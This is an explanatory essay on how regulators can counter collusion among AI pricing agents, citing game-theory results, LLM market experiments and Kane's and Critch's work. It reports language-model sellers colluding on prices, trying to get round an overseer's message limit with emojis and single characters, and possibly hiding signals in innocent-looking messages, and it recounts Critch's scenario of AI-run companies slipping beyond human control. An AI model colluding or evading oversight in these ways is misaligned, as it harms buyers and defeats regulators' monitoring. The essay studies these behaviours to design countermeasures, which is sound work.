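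The theorem holds for players who learn by any method that keeps their regret, with payments included, within a known limit. The mediator must know everyone's payoffs and see what each player did. It can pay players but can't fine them. Payments alone can steer players to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. For other equilibria, the mediator also has to recommend actions to the players.

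Steering is harder in games with several steps if the mediator sees only the moves that players make. In one example with n players, everyone would do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. The mediator must persuade a player to hunt the stag even while the others hunt hares, and can avoid also paying in the good equilibrium only by paying in situations that rarely arise. The payment has to exceed n/2, so no fixed limit on a single payment works for every such game. If the limit can rise with the number of rounds, T, steering is possible, but the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8).

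The theorem doesn't cover some pricing programs. A program that has stopped learning won't discover a new bonus. The vending-machine learners also fail the no-regret condition. They charge $3 because the other machines would match a cut, but regret is calculated with the others' prices held fixed, and against a steady $3, a slightly lower price would have earned more every day. When a price depends on matching, replacing one of the sellers may help more than adding a bonus.

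### Replacing one seller

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market in which the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales each round. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the sellers have no costs. AI agents play strategies that form an equilibrium of the repeated game, and such an equilibrium can sustain a price of 1. Then one seller switches to a no-regret strategy, as a person who sets prices by hand might.

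Suppose ten agents are in an equilibrium where they all charge 1 and share the sales, so each earns 0.1 a round. No seller can then earn more than about 0.1 by switching to another strategy. This includes a no-regret strategy, which earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. A fixed price of 0.5 wins the sale whenever the others all charge more than 0.5. If they did so in more than a fifth of the rounds, the seller who switched would earn more than 0.1. So in at least four-fifths of the rounds after the switch, at least one other seller must charge 0.5 or less.

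Applying this reasoning to every price shows that if one seller switches, and it had earned no more than the median, the average market price is at most (ln N + 1)/N, where N is the number of sellers. This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. If M sellers switch, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), regardless of which sellers switch or what the others do. That is 0.74 when two sellers switch and 0.09 when five do.

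The limit for a single switch assumes that the other agents don't know which one has switched. If they know and can adapt their strategies accordingly, the price can stay high however many sellers there are. A regulator that relies on one independent seller should therefore find out whether the other programs can recognise it.

### Mixing agents and adding sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested different combinations of sellers. The market had the same demand as in Calvano and colleagues' study, with a one-shot equilibrium price of about 1.47 for two sellers. The agents ran on an open language model from DeepSeek. Each combination had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all the prices stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 rounds. The researchers prompted patient agents to weight the next round's profit at 0.95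 and myopic agents to ignore the future.

| Sellers | Price above 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two patient, one of which can't see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |

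Keppo and colleagues predicted the effects of patience and hidden prices from a simple model in which a price cut permanently ends the high price if the rival detects it. Their formula also applies to the firms that each destroy five units of stock. Those firms had to give the next round a weight of at least 0.67, assuming that if one sold everything, the other would be certain to notice. If the chance of noticing is only 50 per cent, the minimum weight rises to 0.80, and at 10 per cent it rises to 0.95.

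Adding sellers had a less regular effect. Keppo and colleagues compared every market with the two-seller equilibrium of 1.47, but the equilibrium changes with the number of sellers. The middle columns below come from solving their demand formula for each market.

| Patient sellers | One-shot equilibrium price | Price that maximises joint profit | Observed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
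| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 |

The five sellers never settled on a price, so their figure is the average of the lowest prices in the last round. That average is only 3 per cent above 1.47, but 15 per cent above the equilibrium for five sellers.

Adding a third seller lowers the one-shot equilibrium price, yet the observed price rose to the level that maximises joint profit. A regulator that considered only the one-shot equilibrium would have wrongly predicted a fall in price. Patient sellers can sustain many prices, so changing the number of sellers can also affect which price they reach.

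### Group size

The number of agents can also change an outcome when there is no market. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and there is no reward for agreement across the whole group. To simulate large groups, the researchers first measured how likely a language model was to choose each word given every possible memory. They did this for four models and eleven word pairs.

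With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 agents that reached agreement chose "African" in 60 per cent of runs. The figure was 72 per cent for groups of 10, 98 per cent for groups of 100 and 100 per cent for groups of 1,000. Group size can also reverse the result. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to agree on "gay". The size at which the result becomes certain ranges from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

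Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for a very large group:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i moves to state k after meeting an agent with memory j. The group is at an equilibrium when these shares stop changing, such as when everyone remembers only one word. In most cases, either one word gives a stable equilibrium or both do. A large group that starts with empty memories follows the average path to the same word every time, but a few chance meetings can lead a small group to the other word.

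A limit on the number of agents could therefore change what they agree on. But Flint and colleagues set the size of each group at the start. If both words are stable, adding agents to a group that has already settled on one might not change its choice.

### Warnings, damages and a random entrant

Garra compared three ways of lowering prices in the same two-seller market, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. A cautious prompt told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. A bolder prompt allowed risky experiments and reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Garra ran each prompt 21 times without regulation, for 300 rounds per run. After adjusting for currency units, the one-shot equilibrium price was 1.473 and the monopoly price was 1.925. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the equilibrium price in 76 per cent of runs with the cautious prompt and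 29 per cent with the bolder one.

Each form of regulation had only seven runs per prompt. The table compares them with the seven unregulated runs that used the same currency units. The collusion index is 0 at the equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Regulation | Price, cautious prompt | Index, cautious prompt | Cautious runs above equilibrium | Price, bolder prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
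| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 |

The warning told the agents that an antitrust regulator was watching the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. With the cautious prompt, it cut the index by more than half, although no penalty ever followed. An agent that believed the warning would have expected high prices to be less profitable, so the warning was more than a request to behave well.

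Garra based the damages on Harrington's model, and the formulas show why a high price was no longer worthwhile. At the monopoly price, each seller earns about 34 a round before damages. If the sellers keep charging that price, damages eventually cost each of them about 16 a round. That leaves about 18, less than the 22 each would earn at the one-shot equilibrium. Damages are small for modest overcharges, so two sellers would maximise their joint profit after damages at a price of about 1.65. The cautious agents averaged 1.508, much closer to the one-shot equilibrium.

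The entrant, whose random prices stayed close to 1.47, lowered the agents' equilibrium price to 1.389. That accounts for only about a fifth of the fall in their actual price, from 1.730 to 1.325. The agents ended up below the new equilibrium, so the entrant lowered their price by more than comparative statics predicts.

Agents given the bolder prompt raised their prices slightly after the warning and after the damages. They had already been charging less than the equilibrium price, and with seven runs the increases may be due to chance.

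Garra started new runs for each form of regulation, so the results indicate where new agents settle. Agents that had already settled at 1.73 might respond differently, especially if they remembered what used to be rewarded, as Cahyono's agents did.

### Written bans and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban to enforcement in a market where two language-model firms each decided how much to make of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels at the Nash equilibrium. They did 90 runs under each regime, using three models in same-model and mixed pairs.

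| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Under the enforced rule, a program checked the firms' public output for signs of collusion. It could issue a warning, then a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

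Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect enforcement to deter collusion if p × S ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a sanction, S its cost and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. Suppose a firm earns 130 a round by dividing the market and 100 by competing. If the fine is 35 per cent of the round's profit, or 45.50, the chance of a fine must be at least 66 per cent. If the fine is the full 130, a chance of about 23 per cent is enough.

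The program had to act often. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. The researchers didn't switch it off partway through a run, so the experiment can't show whether collusion would have returned without it.

The fines may not explain all of the improvement, because the firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover it. The score may also overstate the improvement, since it uses the same two measures that could trigger a sanction. Instead of dividing the market, the firms could have kept prices up by both making less of each product, though the program also looked for firms that moved together. Total profit was 16 per cent lower than with no rule, perhaps partly because of the fines, so the firms didn't make up their losses this way.

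The written ban had a small effect on average, but the effect differed between models. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents scored 3.20 without the ban and 2.40 with it, while GPT-5 Mini pairs scored 2.93 without it and 3.60 with it. Yet when Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion in their one-product market, the average price over five runs fell from 57 per cent above the one-shot equilibrium to 29 per cent below it. At that price, 1.04, the agents barely covered their cost of 1, and either could have earned more by raising its price alone. Perhaps GPT-5 Mini could obey when that meant lowering a single price, but didn't recognise specialisation as collusion.

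In Garra's experiments and those of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, changing the payoffs affected outcomes more than instructions did. The GPT-5 Mini result shows that this does not always hold. An instruction can have a very large effect on a language model, but its effect is harder to predict than a fine's.

### Sellers with another way to coordinate

Garra's agents and those of Keppo and colleagues could only set prices. Their experiments can therefore show which incentives change a price, but not whether a group of agents would look for another way to maintain it.

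*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which five buyers and five sellers traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $100 to each buyer and $80 to each seller, and the sellers could message one another. In some sessions, the prompt included a warning that an overseer was reading the sellers' messages and that colluding sellers would lose their licences. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, it limited every later message to five characters. Other sessions included a message from the chief executive saying that the company would decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy profit margins.

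| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Messages allowed, no pressure | $90.52 |
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Oversight | $86.24 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Oversight and pressure | $96.16 |

Agrawal and colleagues take $90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, each trading at most one lot per round, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand, so the differences between conditions are more informative than whether a price is above or below $90.

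When the chief executive applied pressure, oversight made almost no difference to the price. The threat gave each seller its own reason to hold out for more, whatever the others did, so the member-level benchmark also predicts high asking prices. The high price therefore need not mean that the sellers were defending it as a group against a regulator.

The limit on messages came closer to testing whether the sellers were pursuing a collective goal, because it blocked their usual way of coordinating and left a poorer one open. In some rounds they kept trying to coordinate, using emojis or single characters such as "~", which might mean "keep the price the same". These messages look like attempts to get around the limit, but under oversight alone the sellers' prices became less alike and the average trade price stayed low. Thirty rounds may have been too few for the sellers to agree on a code.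 A tester could run longer sessions and see whether the price recovers as the sellers learn what the symbols mean.

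## What a regulator can shift when the outcome is pursued

If a group pursues an outcome and a rule closes its best route, the group takes the next best one. The rule therefore changes the outcome only by the difference between what the two routes achieve, however strictly the regulator enforces it.

### The gap between routes

Suppose a group's three best routes achieve v₁, v₂ and v₃ of the outcome it pursues, in descending order. Closing the best route reduces what the group achieves by v₁ − v₂. Closing either of the others has no effect, because the group wasn't using them.

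In the two-firm market, a pair that maximises joint profit normally keeps its output down. If the regulator fixes output at 30 units each, the pair's next best option is to destroy stock. If the regulator bans that too, the pair has to sell everything.

| Rules in force | What the pair does | Joint profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes 45 units | 2,025 | 55 |
| Output rule | Makes 60 units and destroys 10 | 1,900 | 50 |
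| Output rule and ban on destroying stock | Makes and sells 60 units | 1,800 | 40 |
| Ban on destroying stock only | Makes 45 units | 2,025 | 55 |

The output rule costs the pair 125 a round and lowers the price by 5. Adding the ban costs the pair another 100 and lowers the price by another 10. The firms therefore have more reason to fight the output rule, even though it helps buyers less. If the pair has a price target of 55, the output rule leaves the price at 55, and adding the ban lowers it to 40.

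A charge on destroying stock can replace the ban if the pair pursues joint profit. At 10 per unit, the joint-profit pair destroys only 5 units and the price is 45. At 20 it destroys none, so a higher charge has no further effect. A pair with a price target would still destroy 15 units at a charge of 20, paying 300 a round.

The economist Edward Kane applied similar arithmetic to American rules that kept banking separate from businesses such as insurance, in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition* (1984). He argued that such a rule wastes whichever is smaller, the cost of getting round it or the savings that firms give up by obeying it. In his example, one firm can supply two services for 8, while two specialised firms need 10. Getting round the rule costs 3, more than the 2 it would save, so the services stay separate. New technology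 then lowers the cost of joint supply to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. Avoidance now saves 3 for a cost of 2, so firms get round the rule. If enforcement costs 3 throughout, society pays 5 both before and after the change, but afterwards the services are no longer separate.

### The order of rules, and rules on outcomes

The ban on destroying stock has no effect by itself, because the pair isn't destroying any. A regulator that tried it first might repeal it as useless, although it accounts for 10 of the 15 points when added after the output rule. If the ban comes first, all 15 points appear to come from the output rule. The regulator should judge the two rules together. If it doesn't know the group's other ways to reach the outcome, it can block the one in use and see which the group turns to next, but this gives the group time to adapt between rules.

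A regulator could instead target the outcome directly by capping the price at 40. The pair would then produce 60 units, since each sells for 40 and costs 10. This rule achieves as much as the other two combined, and the regulator doesn't need to know the routes.

But the pair wants profit and can increase it in other ways. Suppose the firms can save 5 per unit by making a shoddier product that every buyer values 5 less. At the capped price of 40 they sell 55 units, and their joint profit rises from 1,800 to 1,925. Two independent firms would gain nothing from this. A regulator that caps the price therefore has to watch quality too. It also has to know that 40 is the right level and revise the cap when costs change.

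### Breaking coordination or changing the goal

All the routes in the table require the firms to act together, so a regulator could try to divide the firms by rewarding one for reporting the other. Under the output rule, each firm earns 950 a round if the pair destroys stock and 900 if they compete. Suppose a firm cares only about its own profit and weights each round at 0.9 times the one before. Losing 50 in every later round is then equivalent to losing 450 now, so the firm will report the other for any reward above 450. A program that maximises joint profit would not report for a reward that came out of the other firm's fine, because the pair would gain nothing.

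A regulator can also cut communication, but this too may only push the group to its next best way of reaching the outcome. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that agents can hide information in innocent-looking messages and can also signal through prices, quantities and timing.

Changing the members' goals affects every route at once. Suppose each program counts a dollar of the other firm's profit as w dollars of its own, so that w is 1 for a joint-profit pair and 0 for independent firms. Without any rule, each firm makes 90/(3 + w) units. Under the output rule, each sells 100/(3 + w) units, up to the 30 it has made.

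| Weight on the other firm's profit (w) | Price without a rule | Price under the output rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 48.57 | 42.86 |
| 1/3 | 46 | 40 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |

The regulator doesn't have to make the programs completely selfish. Once the weight falls to a third, neither firm destroys stock, so the output rule brings the price to 40 without a ban.

For AI systems, the regulator might require each firm to train its program on that firm's profit alone, or forbid competitors from sharing a supplier. Telling the programs to compete would be less reliable, since written bans on collusion have had inconsistent effects. The regulator can check whether the goal has changed by hiding each firm's sales from the others and seeing whether they still destroy stock.

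### Kane's regulatory dialectic

If each new rule leads to avoidance and each form of avoidance leads to another rule, the process can continue indefinitely. Kane called this the *regulatory dialectic*, after Hegel's pattern in which a thesis conflicts with its antithesis to produce a synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, gives the example of the Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold against their loans. After the first accord, banks moved high-yield loans into separate entities that didn't appear on their balance sheets and carried misleadingly low risk ratings. After a long delay, regulators responded with Basel II and III, and Kane expected banks to get around these rules too.

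Another example is American deposit insurance, which covers each depositor at a bank only up to a limit. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2013) describes a network that divided large deposits among its member banks so that each part was below the limit. A single depositor could insure up to $50 million this way, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane thought the authorities were reluctant to reverse such a practice once it became widespread.

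Kane distinguishes avoidance, which is following the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, from evasion, which is breaking the rule. A parent can punish a child for either. A government can punish evasion under the existing rule but usually needs a new rule to stop avoidance.

The dialectic doesn't require a collective goal. The depositor gets more insurance, the bank keeps the deposit and the network collects a fee, so each has its own reason to take part even if none cares about the total amount of insured deposits. The same was true of most traders who left dark pools. A long history of rules and loopholes is therefore not evidence that an industry pursues a collective goal.

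Banks have often had many routes to choose from. In 1984 Kane counted up to 120 combinations of charter and location that might be open to an American deposit institution, each with its own regulatory climate. With so many alternatives, the next best is probably not much worse than the best, so closing one route achieves little.

Kane wrote that this game "has no stationary equilibrium", because the rules respond to what the firms do. A regulator that revises its rules every few months becomes part of the system, like the marketplace that adjusts its commission every hour. The outcome then depends heavily on how quickly the regulator and the firms adapt to each other. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, hypothesised that bank managers adapted faster than the agencies supervising them, so rapid change could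 overwhelm traditional regulation.

Suppose each new rule lowers the price from 50 to 40 until the firms find another way to bring it back to 50. If they take 3 months to find one and the regulator takes another 12 to ban it, the price averages 48. If the regulator takes only 6 months, the average falls to about 46.67. But if the firms foresee each rule and prepare for it, the price stays at 50. Rules that apply only in certain conditions may be especially vulnerable to circumvention. The Bank of Canada's *The Prudential Toolkit with Shadow Banking* finds that banks are more likely to circumvent rules triggered by a crisis than fixed ones.

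### Outcomes that survive a change of participants

Some outcomes persist when the participants change, because the new participants fill the same roles and face the same pressures. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the processes behind such outcomes *robust agent-agnostic processes*, or RAAPs. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates them with a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing the group's destination.

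Critch's main example is a story about an economy he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt AI software that automates management, and companies that don't adopt it lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer control them and the companies use up resources that humans need to survive. In another version, the companies automate engineering first. In a third, the banks that the companies bypassed in the original story automate to keep up. The ending is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop but prefers not to treat the process as an agent.

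The walkers and the Production Web would respond differently to the test. If roadworks close a street, the walkers take another because they all want to reach the restaurant. In the Production Web, no company needs to want a fully automated economy. Suppose automating a department saves a company 10 a year. If a government bans automated management, companies can still save 10 by automating engineering, so automation keeps spreading. Each company does this for its own benefit, even though the result looks like a collective counter-move. A levy of 12 on each automated department would remove the reason to automate, so the spread should stop, whereas a group that wanted automation for its own sake might continue at a loss.

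So a RAAP driven by competition should survive the replacement of any participant and the closing of particular routes, but shift when the competitive pressure changes. Cahyono's experiments show something similar on a small scale. After one agent was replaced, joint acceptance often returned, but only while the reward continued. When the newcomer came from a different model, the participants' identities didn't matter much if either agent ran on DeepSeek. Joint acceptance returned within five episodes in 56 of 60 of those runs, compared with only 13 of 30 between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini.

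Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure and giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. He also wants each AI system to have strong preferences against harming humanity, and regards the two approaches as complementary. In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that better cooperation would help, but thought its stories depended mainly on AI systems failing to serve their own users. He asked why shareholders would stop receiving anything from a company if its AI chief executive really served them.

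Christiano also thought that such service would lose out to competition only slowly. He imagined an investor who saves 95 per cent of their income in a world where the average is 99 per cent. He estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

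Critch replied that each board might wish every company would slow down, yet tell its own AI chief executive to check in less often because rivals were moving faster. Christiano considered a system misaligned if it drifted from its owners' wishes in this way. Another commenter questioned whether companies face such pressure, since large ones can remain inefficient for a long time.

If the outcome is an equilibrium, it depends on both the companies' goals and the pressure they face, so changing either could change it. We would learn little about which matters more by replacing one company's AI system. A better experiment would simulate the whole economy and give every company a system that reliably serves its owners, while leaving competition unchanged. Little or no change in the outcome would support Critch's emphasis on competition, while a large change would support Christiano's emphasis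 on alignment.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A regulator often has to act before it knows whether firms are acting together. The output rule alone gives a price of 40 if the two firms act separately and 50 if they act as one. A broader package that also bans destroying stock gives 40 in both cases, but inspections cost an extra K per round. If p is the probability of joint action and B is the value of lowering the price by 10, the package is worth it when

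p × B > K

At a price of 50, buyers purchase 50 units and gain 1,250 in total, which is how much more they would have been willing to pay. At 40, they purchase 60 units and gain 1,800, so B is 550 if the regulator counts only buyers. Firms lose 100 in revenue, so B is 450 if the regulator counts them too. If K is 110, the package is worthwhile when the probability of joint action is above 20 per cent counting only buyers, or above about 24 per cent counting both buyers and firms.

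The regulator doesn't need to know why the firms act together to make this choice. Firms that destroy stock because they fear retaliation can also hold the price at 50, and the ban works on them too. The reason would matter if the regulator were considering a cheaper remedy, such as hiding the firms' sales from each other.

Suppose the probability is 30 per cent and only buyers count. The package then gains 0.3 × 550 − 110 = 55 a round on average. The regulator could instead introduce the output rule, watch for 20 rounds, and add the ban only if the price settles near 50. Waiting gains nothing extra during those 20 rounds, but afterwards it gains 0.3 × (550 − 110) = 132 a round on average, because the regulator pays for inspections only if it needs them. Waiting is better if the rules will last at least 35 rounds and the regulator can tell from the price how the firms are acting.

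However, a pair that knows the plan could sell everything for 20 rounds to avoid the ban. It would lose 2,000 in profit but could recover this in the next 20 rounds by destroying stock again. The regulator should therefore keep watching and be ready to add the ban later.

### Mistaking history for resistance

A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and treat hysteresis as resistance. For example, after the flat fee has risen to 901 and fallen back to 800, one of the two independent firms is closed and the price is still 55. A regulator that suspected the remaining firm of defending the high price might spend 110 a round on inspections. It could instead pay the closed firm 350 to reopen and make 30 units for one round. The other firm would then cut its output from 45 to 30, and each could earn 100 a round after the fee. The price would fall to 40 and stay there without further payments.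 Over four rounds, this would cost the regulator less than inspections.

For AI agents, the equivalent may be clearing their memories, as Cahyono did after stopping the reward. A regulator that kept raising penalties instead would have been trying to counter a goal the agents may never have had.

Clearing the agents' memories works only if the original cause has gone. While the reward continued, DeepSeek agents with no memories soon learned to accept each other's work again. A reset also wouldn't remove a goal that comes from the agents' training or instructions. If the old outcome returns after a reset, even though the original incentive has gone, the cleared memories can't be the cause, and the regulator has more reason to look for a goal.
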